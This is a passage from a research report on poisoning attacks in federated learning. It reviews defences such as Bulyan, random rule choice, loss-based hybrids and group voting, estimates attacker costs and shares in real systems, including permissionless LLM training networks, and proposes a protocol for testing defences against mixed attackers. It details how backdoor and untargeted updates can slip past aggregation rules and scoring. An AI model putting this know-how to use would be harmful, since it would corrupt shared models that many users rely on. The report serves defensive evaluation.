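Bulyan did worse than both of its stages at shifts of 0.25 and 1, and slightly better than both at 0.5. The trimming stage removed a larger fraction of the malicious values than a trimmed mean on its own, but so few honest values remained that the attackers' share of the average was still higher. This share doesn't fully explain the accuracy, since it was 60% at 0.5, where Bulyan beat both stages. At a shift of 1.5, Multi-Krum caught every attacker and Bulyan benefited, which fits the idea that filters handle large deviations well.

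In each of these runs, all the attackers used the same method and the same shift. In the study's "hybrid" attack, every malicious client combines the same two kinds of change in its update, so this attack does not involve mixed attackers either. It reduced accuracy to as little as 15.5% on IID data. A malicious client can pass both a test of its whole update's distance and a test of each parameter, so passing both is weak evidence that a client is honest.

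### Choosing a rule at random

A server can switch between rules instead of applying several in sequence. Yi and colleagues use sneak and siege attacks to argue that no fixed rule is best in every case. Attackers can also tailor their updates to a fixed rule. *MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the server draw one rule at random in each round, after the updates have arrived. Even attackers who know the whole pool of rules can't know which one the server will use.

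Suppose the pool has $M$ rules and an attack defeats $q$ of them, so that their output on average points in a direction that raises the loss. The guarantee requires the good rules to outweigh the defeated ones:

$$\frac{M-q}{M}\,\beta-\frac{q}{M}\,\lambda L>0,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{M}{q}>1+\frac{\lambda L}{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the least progress that any undefeated rule makes, measured by the inner product of its average output and the true gradient. $\lambda$ is the length of the largest average output of a defeated rule, and $L$ is the length of the largest gradient, so a defeated rule can do at most $\lambda L$ harm. The guarantee also requires that the rules' outputs do not vary too much.

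If $\lambda L$ is three times $\beta$, the defence works only if the attack defeats fewer than a quarter of the rules. The experiments used a pool of 64 rules, so the attack could defeat at most 15. The pool contained 16 variants each of the median, Krum, the geometric median and Bulyan, made by changing how distance is measured. An attack that defeats all 16 variants of one rule would exceed the limit, so a pool of 64 related rules may be much less diverse than its size suggests.

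The condition can't hold throughout training. At the best model the true gradient is zero, so no rule makes any progress by this measure. But $\lambda$ and $L$ don't shrink there, because they are maxima over all models. The guarantee is most useful early in training, when there is still clear progress to make.

The inequality holds for any set of malicious updates, including a mixture, as long as $q$ counts the rules that the mixture as a whole defeats. IPM with a small factor beats Krum, and with a large factor it beats the median. If a group could split between the two factors and still beat both families of rules, $q$ would be 32 and the guarantee would require $\lambda L$ to be smaller than $\beta$. However, each half would have fewer clients than the full group, so it might beat neither family.

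Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues used 12 clients, usually with two malicious ones, and all attackers in a run followed the same method, so they did not test a mixed group of attackers. In one test, the strength of the attack varied at random, which did less damage than a consistent attack designed for one rule. On MNIST, choosing the rule at random came within one point of an average over honest clients only, under both weak and strong IPM. It always did better than the worst rule in the pool and worse than the best. Random choice can therefore keep a server that can't tell which rule is right from relying entirely on the worst one.

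Against an adaptive attacker, the random defence kept accuracy on MNIST at about 92%, compared with 85% to 87% for the median and 83% to 85% for Krum. In each round the attacker tried four strengths and picked the most harmful one. It knew the rule when attacking Krum or the median, but against the random defence it optimised for one rule drawn from the pool, which was usually not the one the server then used. A better attacker could try the four strengths on all 64 rules, which would take only 256 calculations per round, and choose the strength that does the most harm on average.

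The method is not designed to stop backdoors. If a quarter of the rules let a backdoor through, it enters the model in about 25 of every 100 rounds, while average progress on the main task can remain good. Even occasional failures may be enough for a backdoor to persist, since a single scaled-up update left a lasting one on CIFAR-10 in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

### Choosing a rule by its results

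A server with root data can test defence rules before choosing one. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) considers a server that knows neither the attack nor the number of attackers. In its Hybrid-R method, the server runs every rule in its pool each round, measures each resulting model's loss on 100 root examples, and adopts the model with the lowest loss. Hybrid-R resembles the meta-Stackelberg study's learned choice of defence settings, but it requires no training against simulated attackers.

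Their other method, Hybrid-NR, needs no root data. The server again runs every rule, then passes the results to FreqFed as if they were clients' updates. FreqFed separates each update into slowly and rapidly varying parts, much as image compression does. It then groups the updates by the angles between their slowly varying parts and averages the largest group. Each rule in the pool receives every client's update, so Hybrid-NR avoids the problem in Bulyan, where one filter's mistakes carry over to the next. But if most rules fail in the same way, their results could form the largest group.

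Another option would be to keep only the clients that every filter accepts. Yue and colleagues rejected this because filters disagree so often on non-IID data that there might be no clients left. Even with two filters, if each independently rejects 30% of honest clients, only 49% of honest clients pass both.

The experiments used 30 clients with non-IID data, up to half of them malicious, and covered phone-sensor records, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one scenario, the researchers averaged the results of separate runs with different attacks. In another, the attack changed from round to round. In the scenario most relevant to mixed attackers, two equal groups attacked in the same round, one using Neurotoxin and the other using IPM or ROP. ROP is an untargeted attack that pushes the model partly perpendicular to its training direction.

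FreqFed, used without other defences, withstood Neurotoxin and IPM separately but failed when half of the attackers used each. The total share of attackers was the same, so this is close to a matched control and some of the best evidence that a mixture of attacks can break a defence that withstands each one alone. However, FreqFed may have failed because splitting the attackers made each group smaller. With 20% of the clients malicious, there are six attackers of one kind or three of each. Yue and colleagues noticed that FreqFed's grouping method tends to place very small groups of attackers with the honest clients, and FreqFed failed against ROP alone when only 10% of the clients were malicious. Runs with three Neurotoxin clients alone and three IPM clients alone would help separate the effect of group size from that of combining the attacks.

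The opposite happened with Balance, which accepts updates close enough to one the server computes from root data. Neurotoxin alone lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points, while each mixture lowered it by less than 40. Hybrid-R and Hybrid-NR outperformed all the single defences against both mixtures and remained effective when the attacks changed between rounds.

Yue and colleagues measured only the drop in test accuracy, so these results are weak evidence of whether the backdoor worked. Their version of Neurotoxin was far from hidden, since it alone lowered Balance's test accuracy by more than 40 points. Hybrid-R doesn't check for backdoors either, because it selects a model by its loss on the root data. If one rule produces a clean model with a loss of 0.52 and another produces a backdoored model with a loss of 0.50, the server adopts the backdoored one.

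The hybrids also take longer to combine updates. On CIFAR-10, Hybrid-R took 1.3 seconds and Hybrid-NR took 1.6, against 0.25 to 0.41 for the individual rules that were timed. A server that doesn't know the number of attackers also has to guess it for rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean. When Yue and colleagues designed an attack specifically for the hybrids, it lowered Hybrid-R's accuracy by 5 to 15 points more than the other attacks did when 30% to 50% of the clients were malicious. Using more root examples reduced the damage.

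### Separate groups and a final vote

Mazetto and Zarpelão (2026), in *A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe a three-part defence that trains several global models instead of one.

1. The server assigns clients to random groups of about three or five, and averages each group's models into a separate global model.
2. Every client tests all of these models on its own validation data and continues training from the best one.
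3. After training, the models vote on each new input, and the most common answer wins.

Mazetto and Zarpelão tested label flipping, setting all of a client's parameters to zero, adding noise and scaling gradients, each in separate runs. No run combined attacks or included a backdoor. They also tested the defence without the choice of model and then without the final vote. The full defence did better than both reduced versions in every test, so the two parts complement each other, at least against these attacks.

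On MNIST with 50 clients, the micro-averaged F1 score, which equals accuracy when every input has one label, stayed above 0.82 with 90% of the clients malicious for every attack except added noise. Under added noise, it stayed above 0.85 with up to 70% malicious. Krum, the trimmed mean and the median kept the score above 0.8 under label flipping and zeroed parameters only with up to about 20% malicious clients. The gains were smaller on phone-sensor data, where the clients differ more.

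The result with 90% malicious clients is hard to reconcile with the design. If 45 of 50 clients are malicious and each group has three, about 72% of groups contain no honest client. In the label-flipping test, malicious clients label everything as 0, so the wrong answer should win the vote. The main tests apparently let malicious clients choose the best model honestly in the second step, which may explain the high score. When Mazetto and Zarpelão had them choose the worst model instead, performance was stable only up to about 50% malicious clients.

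They argue that the vote is safe as long as most clients are honest. But even then, most groups can still contain an attacker. If half of the clients are malicious and each group has three clients, only about 12% of groups have no attacker. The defence then has to rely on honest clients outweighing attackers inside the groups, or on the choice of model in the second step.

Attackers with different goals could make it easier for the correct answer to win the vote. Suppose seven of 15 models are clean and answer correctly. If the eight corrupted models all give the same wrong answer, it wins by eight votes to seven. If they split evenly between two wrong answers, the correct answer wins with seven votes against four for each wrong one.

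The choice of model could have the opposite effect. A backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on a client's validation data, so honest clients may adopt it and carry the backdoor into other groups. If 15 models score about equally well and one has a backdoor, a client has roughly a one in 15 chance of choosing it. If untargeted attackers ruin ten of the clean models, the chance rises to one in five. The untargeted attackers would then help the backdoor client without coordinating with it.

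## Evidence from practical systems on which mixtures are likely

A web search found no documented case of attackers with different goals in a working federated system, so estimates of how likely such mixtures are depend mainly on what each attacker would need. Mixtures look most plausible in open training networks, where anyone can join and some participants can earn money by cheating. They look least plausible among phones, where each attacker would need a huge number of devices. In a network of a few institutions, two independent attackers would rarely be present together, but if they were, both would take part in every round.

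### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) retested six backdoor attacks without several advantages that earlier experiments had given them.

| Common assumption in attack papers | Condition in the new tests |
|---|---|
| Attackers take part in fixed rounds | The server picks 10 of 100 clients at random |
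| 20% to 50% of clients are malicious | 1% to 10% are malicious |
| Attackers see honest clients' updates | Attackers see only one another's updates |
| Attackers scale up their updates | No scaling |
| Clients have similar data, devices and connections | All three vary |
| Attack success in the last round is what counts | Average success over the last tenth of training, and how much it varies |

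The backdoors became less reliable, but several attacks still had high success rates on small photographs, film reviews and news articles. On hospital records, only EdgeCase, which targets rare kinds of input, stayed consistently effective. On shopping records, DBA reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but main-task accuracy collapsed at that share, which would have exposed the attack. Adding malicious clients did not always help the attacker. Chen and colleagues changed several conditions at once, so their comparison doesn't show which one mattered most.

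The server in the study used plain averaging with no defence. That may be realistic, because 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms the study surveyed list no protection against poisoning, although a company could add its own. The study tested each attack separately and left out its results for untargeted attacks, so it provides no direct evidence on mixtures.

They may also overcorrect and understate the risk. They call an attack over five consecutive rounds almost impossible because a given client has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being selected in all five. But an attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients needs only one of them to be selected in each round, and the chance of that happening in all five rounds is 13%.

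### Very many phones

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), two of whom worked at Google, worked out in *Back to the Drawing Board* what it would take to attack a system like Google's phone keyboard. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break their security, pay for access to a network of infected devices, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords. An attacker who only feeds bad data to an intact app needs far less access.

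A 2021 study put the realistic share of malicious clients at up to 0.01% for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks had used 20% to 50%, and Jiang and colleagues' later FedGuard tests went up to 90%. The 2021 limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of infected phones. For an app with a billion installations, they still amount to 100,000 phones for model poisoning and a million for data poisoning.

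Even such small shares can do harm without a defence. On handwritten characters, 0.1% of clients with poisoned data lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, and 0.01% with poisoned updates lowered it to 73.4%. With robust aggregation rules, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings when 1% of clients were malicious. All of these attacks were untargeted. Baruch and colleagues expected a server to notice such attacks, but Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a loss of a few points can go unnoticed because the provider doesn't know how accurate the model would otherwise have been.

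Later work partly supports this view. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that model poisoning by up to 1% of clients had a negligible or minor effect. Chen and colleagues repeated the argument about cost, but even their lowest share of malicious clients, 1%, is ten times the 2021 limit for data poisoning.

Larger shares of malicious clients would be much more dangerous, even without coordination. Mouri and colleagues simulated 10,000 clients, with 1% selected per round, defended by SignGuard, which filters updates based on the signs of their values. Untargeted attackers who did not communicate with each other lowered accuracy by 22 points when they made up 5% of clients and by 73 points at 20%. But 5% is 500 times the 2021 limit for model poisoning.

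Several independent attackers could well exist among a billion phones. But if two of them each controlled the same share of the phones and the server selected clients at random, it would seldom select phones from both in the same training round.

| Share that each attacker controls | Rounds that include both, with 50 clients per round | Rounds that include both, with 1,000 clients per round |
|---|---|---|
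| 0.01% | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 430 | 2 in 5 |

Except in the last case, the attackers mostly act in different rounds. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, backdoor clients that took turns overwrote one another's backdoors. But the newer Mirage backdoors lasted for 900 rounds after the attack ended, so attackers who never take part in the same round could still affect the same final model.

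### What fake and compromised clients cost and know

Large phone apps have protections against fake devices, but smaller systems may not. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares fake clients, which an attacker creates, with compromised clients, which the attacker takes over from real users.

An attacker can use free software to run many fake phones on one computer. These fake clients see the global models that the server sends them but have no real data. In the attack tested for this case, they choose a useless random model and push the global model towards it in every round. A compromised client has real data, so the attacker can estimate what honest updates look like and search for the most harmful update that will get past the aggregation rule.

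Mozaffari and colleagues assumed that an attacker can buy control of infected devices, such as traffic cameras, for $1 each, and that 1% of them run the federated application. The attacker would therefore have to buy 10,000 devices, for $10,000, to get 100 compromised clients, while 100 fake clients would cost $100.

They also tested a hybrid attacker, who compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to fake clients. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a system that started with 1,000 real clients.

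| Malicious clients | Accuracy with the median, 20% malicious (%) | Cost | Accuracy with norm bounding, 10% malicious (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fake | 32.8 | $251 | 52.5 | $112 |
| One compromised, the rest fake | 13.3 | $250 | 49.5 | $111 |
| Three compromised, the rest fake | 11.7 | $300 | 46.2 | $300 |
| Five compromised, the rest fake | 11.5 | $500 | 44.8 | $500 |
| All compromised | 10.6 | $20,000 | 41.7 | $10,000 |

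Against the median, an attacker with one compromised client did nearly as much damage as an attacker whose clients were all compromised, at about one-eightieth of the cost. Better knowledge may not fully explain the difference from the attacker with only fake clients, who also used a different attack method. The dollar amounts depend on the two assumptions about infected devices, so I trust the ranking of the costs more than the amounts themselves.

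The hybrid attacker is a single attacker with one goal, so these experiments don't test mixed attackers. However, the costs affect which mixtures are likely. Several unrelated attackers can afford to join the same system if $100 buys 100 fake clients, but few can if every malicious client requires a break-in. Fake clients also suit some goals better than others. A backdoor client has to keep the model accurate on ordinary inputs, which is hard without realistic data, while an untargeted attacker or a free-rider doesn't have to.

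### A few institutions

A network of hospitals or banks has between two and about 100 clients, all of which take part in every round. An attacker could get in through phishing or malware, or a dishonest employee could alter the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered model poisoning unlikely in such networks because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* makes the same assumption. Both assessments are based on judgement rather than measured rates of intrusion.

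A single break-in also matters far more in a federation of ten hospitals than in one made up of phones, because it makes 10% of the clients malicious. Two compromised hospitals raise that to 20%, a share common in laboratory tests.

Two independent attackers are possible but much less likely than one. Suppose each of 20 institutions independently has a 1% chance of containing an attacker during training. The chance of at least one attacker is then 18%, and the chance of at least two is 1.7%. A flaw in software that all the institutions use could let one intruder into several at once, but that intruder would probably pursue the same goal at each. A more likely mixture is one malicious institution alongside another that sends bad updates by mistake, for example because its records are mislabelled.

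Shejwalkar and colleagues found that untargeted data poisoning was completely ineffective in this kind of network, even when the server used plain averaging. A more recent study of fine-tuning shows that targeted attacks can be more effective.

### Poisoning and privacy leakage in fine-tuning

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) started with an accurate model that recognises ten kinds of sketch. Ten clients with non-IID data then trained only its last layer for 50 rounds, all taking part in each one. In one attack, malicious clients relabelled their circles as doughnuts. In the other, they added a small white pattern to 20% of their images and labelled those as doughnuts.

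The table shows attack success rates in per cent. For FLTrust, the server held 1,000 root examples.

| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled (%) | Label flipping, averaging | Label flipping, FLTrust | Backdoor, averaging | Backdoor, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3 | 12.6 | 0.8 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
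| 5 of 10 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 31.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 of 10 | 100 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 54.7 | 50.2 |

Three clients that flipped labels did more damage than five because the three held most of the circles. In a small network, which institutions an attacker controls can therefore matter more than how many. The backdoor reduced main-task accuracy by at most 0.8 points under averaging, so a server that monitored only accuracy would probably have missed it.

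FLTrust did far better in Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiments than in the meta-Stackelberg study, where five backdoor clients reached 100% success against it. Perifanis and Pavlidis's malicious clients could change only 1.3% of the model's parameters and had 50 rounds instead of 500, and the server had five times as many root examples. Their backdoor's success under FLTrust was still rising slowly when training ended. They ran each setting only once, and their attackers did not adapt to the defence.

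The researchers also tested what a curious server could infer about the clients' data. From one client's update, based on five sketches, the server recovered every label, but its reconstructed images looked like typical examples of each class rather than the client's own drawings. Given only the combined update of five or ten clients, it got 75% of the label counts right, less than the 80% it would have got by assuming equal numbers of each class.

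Perifanis and Pavlidis did not run the privacy and poisoning attacks together, or combine label flipping with the backdoor. The privacy attack comes from a curious server rather than a malicious client, so even a joint run would not involve mixed attackers as defined here. But the defences against the two threats conflict, because secure aggregation would hide the updates that revealed the labels, and FLTrust in its usual form needs to see those updates.

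### Open networks that pay participants

The clearest practical signs of attackers with different goals come from training networks that anyone can join. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on such a network and paying participants in digital tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same scoring system, Gauntlet, for a 72-billion-parameter model. About 20 participants contributed to that model, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), so each made up roughly 5% of the network. In both runs, unlike in ordinary federated learning, the organisers assign the training data, but participants still send updates for the network to combine.

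Payment gives participants a reason to become free-riders. A participant can copy someone else's update, or register several times and submit the same update under each name. The network's guide on Learn Bittensor warns of heavy penalties for copying. Gauntlet checks for it by measuring how much an update $\Delta$ reduces the loss on a set of data $D$:

$$\text{score}(\Delta, D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta-\beta\Delta, D)$$

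Here $\theta$ is the current model, $L$ its loss and $\beta$ a small step size. An honest participant's update should score higher on the data assigned to that participant than on random data. A copied update has no such advantage, because the copier didn't train on its own assigned data.

The organisers also prepared for oversized updates, deliberate poisoning and participants whose models had fallen out of step. Lidin and colleagues (2025) report that scaling all updates to the same length greatly reduced the effect of misbehaving participants. Their term for such participants covers both attackers and honest faults, so this result doesn't establish that different kinds of attacker were present. They also acknowledge that some malicious behaviour could escape detection. For instance, a backdoor update that lowers the loss on ordinary data could score well.

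The most plausible mixture in such a network is therefore several free-riders, some faulty participants, and perhaps an occasional saboteur. Experiments with mixed attackers have rarely included free-riders. The closest case is the mimic attack in Wang and colleagues' tests, where the attacker also copies an honest client, but to distort the average.

### Why the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence

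The search found no mixed incident, but it did not cover news archives or incident databases. Its only lead was a paper by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues (2025). *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* describes cases from healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles, based on "documented incidents, academic research, or industry reports". That description could also cover laboratory studies, and the abstract names no incident.

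A more thorough search might not find much evidence either. The server can't inspect the clients' data, and with secure aggregation it can't see their individual updates. A backdoor may leave accuracy almost unchanged, and a small loss of accuracy can look like a normal effect of difficult data. Mixtures are even harder to recognise, because an operator who finds one attacker may blame that attacker for all the damage and stop looking. Companies also have little reason to publish what they find.

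If only one mixed attack in 20 became public, for example, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no report after ten such attacks.

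## How to test a defence against mixed attackers

Nobody has documented a mixed attack on a working system, so a team has to simulate one to test its defence. Two public benchmarks can help with this. Blades has untargeted attacks but no backdoors, and BackFed has the reverse. Both run one attack at a time unless the user writes extra code.

Testing a defence against mixed attackers also takes more comparison runs than testing it against a single attack. The protocol below combines established practice with this report's own proposals, which have no published trials. The checklist at the end marks which are which.

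### What the benchmarks can run

Li, Ju and colleagues (2022) presented a simulator in *Blades* and later extended it into a benchmark with six attacks: added noise, label flipping, sign flipping, ALIE, IPM and Min-Max. The Blades code page lists no backdoor attacks. A configuration file can name several attacks, but the program runs each in a separate trial. The example file names label flipping and IPM and produces 12 trials, none of which combines the two attacks.

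Blades' documentation page *Customize Attack* shows a way round this. A run has one "adversary", a piece of code that loops over the malicious clients and sets each one's behaviour. In the example they all flip labels, but a user could write an adversary that makes ten clients flip signs and five add a trigger to their images. ALIE and IPM need more care, because their code runs after local training and replaces the malicious clients' updates. The ALIE example computes one update for all of them, so a user mixing attacks would have to make it leave the other attackers' updates alone. The user would also have to write the code that measures attack success.

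*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides 14 backdoor attacks and 17 defences. Its usual image test has 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and the server samples 10 clients per round. Each attack that manipulates updates has its own class of malicious client, so adding a sign-flipping class should be simple. But all malicious clients share one store of attacker resources, such as triggers, and independent attackers would need separate stores. Dao and colleagues describe no run with two kinds of attacker. They also assume that the server has no clean data, so their experiments leave out defences that need it, such as FLTrust.

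BackFed is probably the easier starting point for simulating a mixture of backdoor and untargeted clients, since it already samples clients and measures attack success. Dao and colleagues describe another option, FLPoison, as covering both backdoors and other data poisoning. In their speed test with 100 clients per round, FLPoison took more than seven times as long as BackFed.

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) provides a library whose attacks and aggregation rules also work on plain lists of numbers, outside a training run. Its example gives every malicious client a copy of the same attack vector. Replacing some of the copies with vectors from a different attack gives a one-round test of a mixture in a few lines of code.

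Whatever tool they use, testers should check that each attack reproduces its known result alone before combining it with others. The 2026 abstract of *BackFed* reports that bugs in the official code of several attacks inflated their performance. One bug let A3FL's poisoned images take impossible pixel values, and the attack became much weaker when Dao and colleagues fixed it. Defence code can also have bugs. Lian and colleagues had to repeat all their CIFAR-10 defence runs because their first version passed the network's normalisation statistics through the defences.

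### Six runs for one mixture

Suppose attack A is an untargeted attack using 10 of 100 clients, and attack B is a backdoor using 5. A full comparison takes six runs.

| Run | Untargeted clients | Backdoor clients | Honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A alone | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| B alone | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| All A | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| All B | 0 | 15 | 85 |

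The first four runs give the interaction between the attacks. If $Y$ is any measure, such as accuracy, then

$$I = Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_0$$

where $Y_{AB}$ is its value with both attacks, $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ its values with one, and $Y_0$ its value with neither. $I$ is zero if the effects simply add up. This is the standard calculation for an experiment with two factors. Applying it to attackers with different goals is a proposal. The meaning of the sign depends on the measure.

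| Measure | Positive interaction | Negative interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Main-task accuracy | Less damage than the sum of the separate effects | More damage than the sum |
| Attack success rate | The backdoor works better than the separate effects predict | The backdoor works worse |
| Fairness gap | The model is less fair than predicted | The model is fairer |
| Share of honest clients rejected | The server rejects more honest clients than predicted | The server rejects fewer |

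Combining attacks can do more damage than expected on one of the two main measures and less on the other. When LMP and DBA both attacked FLTrust with NeuroClip in the meta-Stackelberg study, accuracy was 5.7 points lower than their separate effects would predict (an interaction of $60.3-70.8-66.2+71.0=-5.7$). The backdoor's success rate was also lower than predicted, by 15.1 points ($84.2-10.4-99.5+10.6=-15.1$), which means the 
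backdoor worked less well.

The formula is misleading when a measure is already near its limit. Suppose accuracy is 70% without an attack, 15% under either attack alone and 10% under both. The interaction is +50 points, which suggests that the attackers obstructed each other, but accuracy can hardly fall below 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. It is better to choose attacks that each lower accuracy by only a few points, and to publish all four values alongside the interaction.

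Identical attackers can also produce an interaction. Li, Ngai and Voigt show that if $M$ of $K$ clients use IPM with a factor of $\epsilon$, plain averaging returns the honest average multiplied by

$$\frac{K-M(1+\epsilon)}{K}$$

With 20 clients and $\epsilon=2$, five attackers reduce the step to 0.25 of its proper length, and ten reduce it to −0.5 of that length. If we split the ten attackers into two groups of five, A and B, either group alone only slows training, but together they reverse it. The interaction for accuracy would be strongly negative, even though the attackers are identical.

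The last two runs in the table are controls for this error. Each has 15 attackers, like the mixed run, but all of one kind. If the mixed group lowers accuracy more than either uniform group, the mixing itself made the attackers more dangerous. If the drop is between those of the uniform groups, the number of attackers may explain the damage. Lian and colleagues used such a control for split triggers, and extending it to attackers with different goals is a proposal.

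The main test of whether the untargeted clients help the backdoor is to compare "B alone" with "both", since these two controls can't settle that question. However, the mixed run also has ten fewer honest clients. An optional seventh run can separate the two effects by having the ten untargeted clients send an update of zero. If the backdoor gains as much as it did in the mixed run, the gain came from the missing honest clients and not from the untargeted attack.

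All of these runs should share the same starting model, division of data and sequence of sampled clients, as the runs by Lian and colleagues did. The same ten clients should also carry out attack A in "A alone", "both" and "all A", because on non-IID data, choosing different clients would change which honest data the model loses.

### How often the attackers meet

When the server samples clients, a run with both kinds of attacker contains many rounds with only one kind or neither. With 10 clients sampled from 100, the chance that a round includes both kinds is

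$$1-\frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}}-\frac{\binom{95}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}}+\frac{\binom{85}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} = 1-0.330-0.584+0.181 = 0.267$$

The first fraction is the chance of drawing no untargeted client, the second the chance of drawing no backdoor client, and the third the chance of drawing neither. About 27% of rounds therefore include both kinds of attacker. Another 40% include only untargeted attackers, 15% only backdoor clients, and 18% no attackers.

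A test can still be valid if the two kinds of attacker are seldom present in the same round, since they also affect each other through the shared model. But a weak interaction might only mean that they seldom took part in the same round. Researchers should therefore report how many updates of each kind reached the server and in how many rounds both kinds were present.

An attack's success can depend on when the attackers take part. Dao and colleagues tested DBA on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging and randomly sampled attackers. Its attack success rate was 37.8%, compared with 58.2% when every attacker used the same whole trigger. DBA did better when they made the attackers take part together, as in the original DBA experiments.

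Two fixed schedules can separate the effect attackers have on each other by appearing in the same round from the effect they have through the shared model. Over 200 rounds, random sampling would deliver about 200 untargeted updates and 100 backdoor updates. In the "together" schedule, the server receives two untargeted updates and one backdoor update in each of 100 rounds, and only honest updates in the other 100. In the "apart" schedule, it receives two untargeted updates in every odd round and one backdoor update in every even round. The totals are identical, so any difference in results comes from the timing. This test is a proposal, and it matters most for defences that compare clients within a round.

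### A separate measure for each goal

*Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey with its own benchmark, reports the accuracy lost compared with an attack-free run and, separately, the success rate on backdoored data. A test with mixed attackers needs a separate measure for each goal. It needs to measure the gap between groups if some clients attack fairness, and the number of fake updates that earned a reward if some are free-riders.

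The measures also have to come from the same model at the same time. Dao and colleagues tested RLR, a rule that reverses the learning direction for some parameters, on handwritten characters. Attack success was only 0.2% in the backdoor tests, which started from an already accurate model. In a test without attackers that started from scratch, a model trained with RLR reached just 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. Because the two RLR figures come from different runs, we can't tell whether the model that resisted the backdoor was still accurate.

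A simple rule would prevent a ruined model from counting as a success. The backdoor counts as defeated only if

- attack success is close to its level without an attack, and
- main-task accuracy on the same model is within five points of an attack-free run with plain averaging.

If accuracy falls by more than five points, the result is "model ruined", whatever the attack success rate. The five-point limit is a proposal, and a team could choose another as long as it does so before the runs. Li, Zhou and colleagues similarly trusted their fairness measure only above a minimum accuracy, and Lian and colleagues recommend always reporting accuracy alongside attack success.

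The no-attack level can be well above chance. In Dao and colleagues' tests, IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger, succeeded on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any malicious client had trained the model. The trigger exploited weaknesses already in the clean model. If an attack adjusts its trigger to the model, the no-attack run also needs a trigger adjusted to the clean model.

A backdoor can come and go during training, so a single measurement at the end can miss it. Dao and colleagues report the average attack success over the last 30 attack rounds, the highest success in any round, and the number of rounds after the attack in which success stays above 50%. When they tested RLR against a simple trigger on CIFAR-10, the defence would have seemed nearly to work from the 11.3% average alone, but attack success peaked at 100% and stayed above 50% in 97 rounds after the attack.

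### Who gets through and who gets thrown out

For a defence that rejects clients, the overall detection rate can hide a complete failure against one kind of attacker. With 10 untargeted and 5 backdoor clients, a server that rejects every untargeted update and accepts every backdoor update still catches about two thirds of the malicious updates. It should therefore report an acceptance rate for each type of attacker:

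$$\text{acceptance rate of type } j = \frac{\text{accepted updates of type } j}{\text{submitted updates of type } j}$$

Lian and colleagues already report the overall rate, but the breakdown by type is a proposal. If the server weights updates instead of rejecting them, each type's share of the total weight is more informative. For the median and trimmed mean, testers can count how many of each client's parameter values are kept.

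Measuring the share of malicious updates that a defence accepts is no substitute for measuring attack success. In Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs with the whole trigger, FLTrust accepted 63.5% of malicious updates and FLAME only 21.8%, yet the backdoor worked 20.6% of the time under FLTrust and 27.7% under FLAME. FLTrust reduces the weight of many updates it accepts, which may explain the difference.

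The server must also report the share of honest clients it rejects, because it can easily catch attackers by rejecting almost everyone. Against DBA on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator found all the malicious updates in Dao and colleagues' tests, but only 13.7% of the updates it flagged were malicious. Flagging every client would have worked about as well, with 15% of flags correct, because rounds with at least one attacker had an average of 1.5 attackers among ten clients. On the handwritten characters, BackdoorIndicator's false-alarm rate was 99.1% in rounds with no attackers.

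### Searching for the worst mixture

A defence that passes against one mixture may fail against another with the same methods in different proportions. If six attackers each choose one of six methods, and only the number using each method matters, the number of possible mixtures is

$$\binom{6+6-1}{6}=\binom{11}{6}=462$$

Six attackers who each use one of six methods can form 462 mixtures. In six of these, every attacker uses the same method, and in only one does each attacker use a different method. The six-attacker test of the truncated-quadratic rule covered only that last mixture. Twelve attackers could form 6,188 mixtures of the same methods. On non-IID data, it also matters which client uses which method, so six attackers have $6^6=46{,}656$ possible assignments.

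Testing all 462 mixtures six times each would take 2,772 runs, or nearly four months at an hour per run. A search that needs less compute, also a proposal, has three stages.

1. Test the six uniform groups and the 15 mixtures in which two methods have three attackers each. This takes 21 runs.
2. Start from the most harmful of the 21 and switch one attacker to another method. A mixture split three and three has ten such neighbours. Move to the worst one and repeat until no switch does more harm.
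3. Run the worst mixture and the worst uniform group again with new random seeds, and report only these new results.

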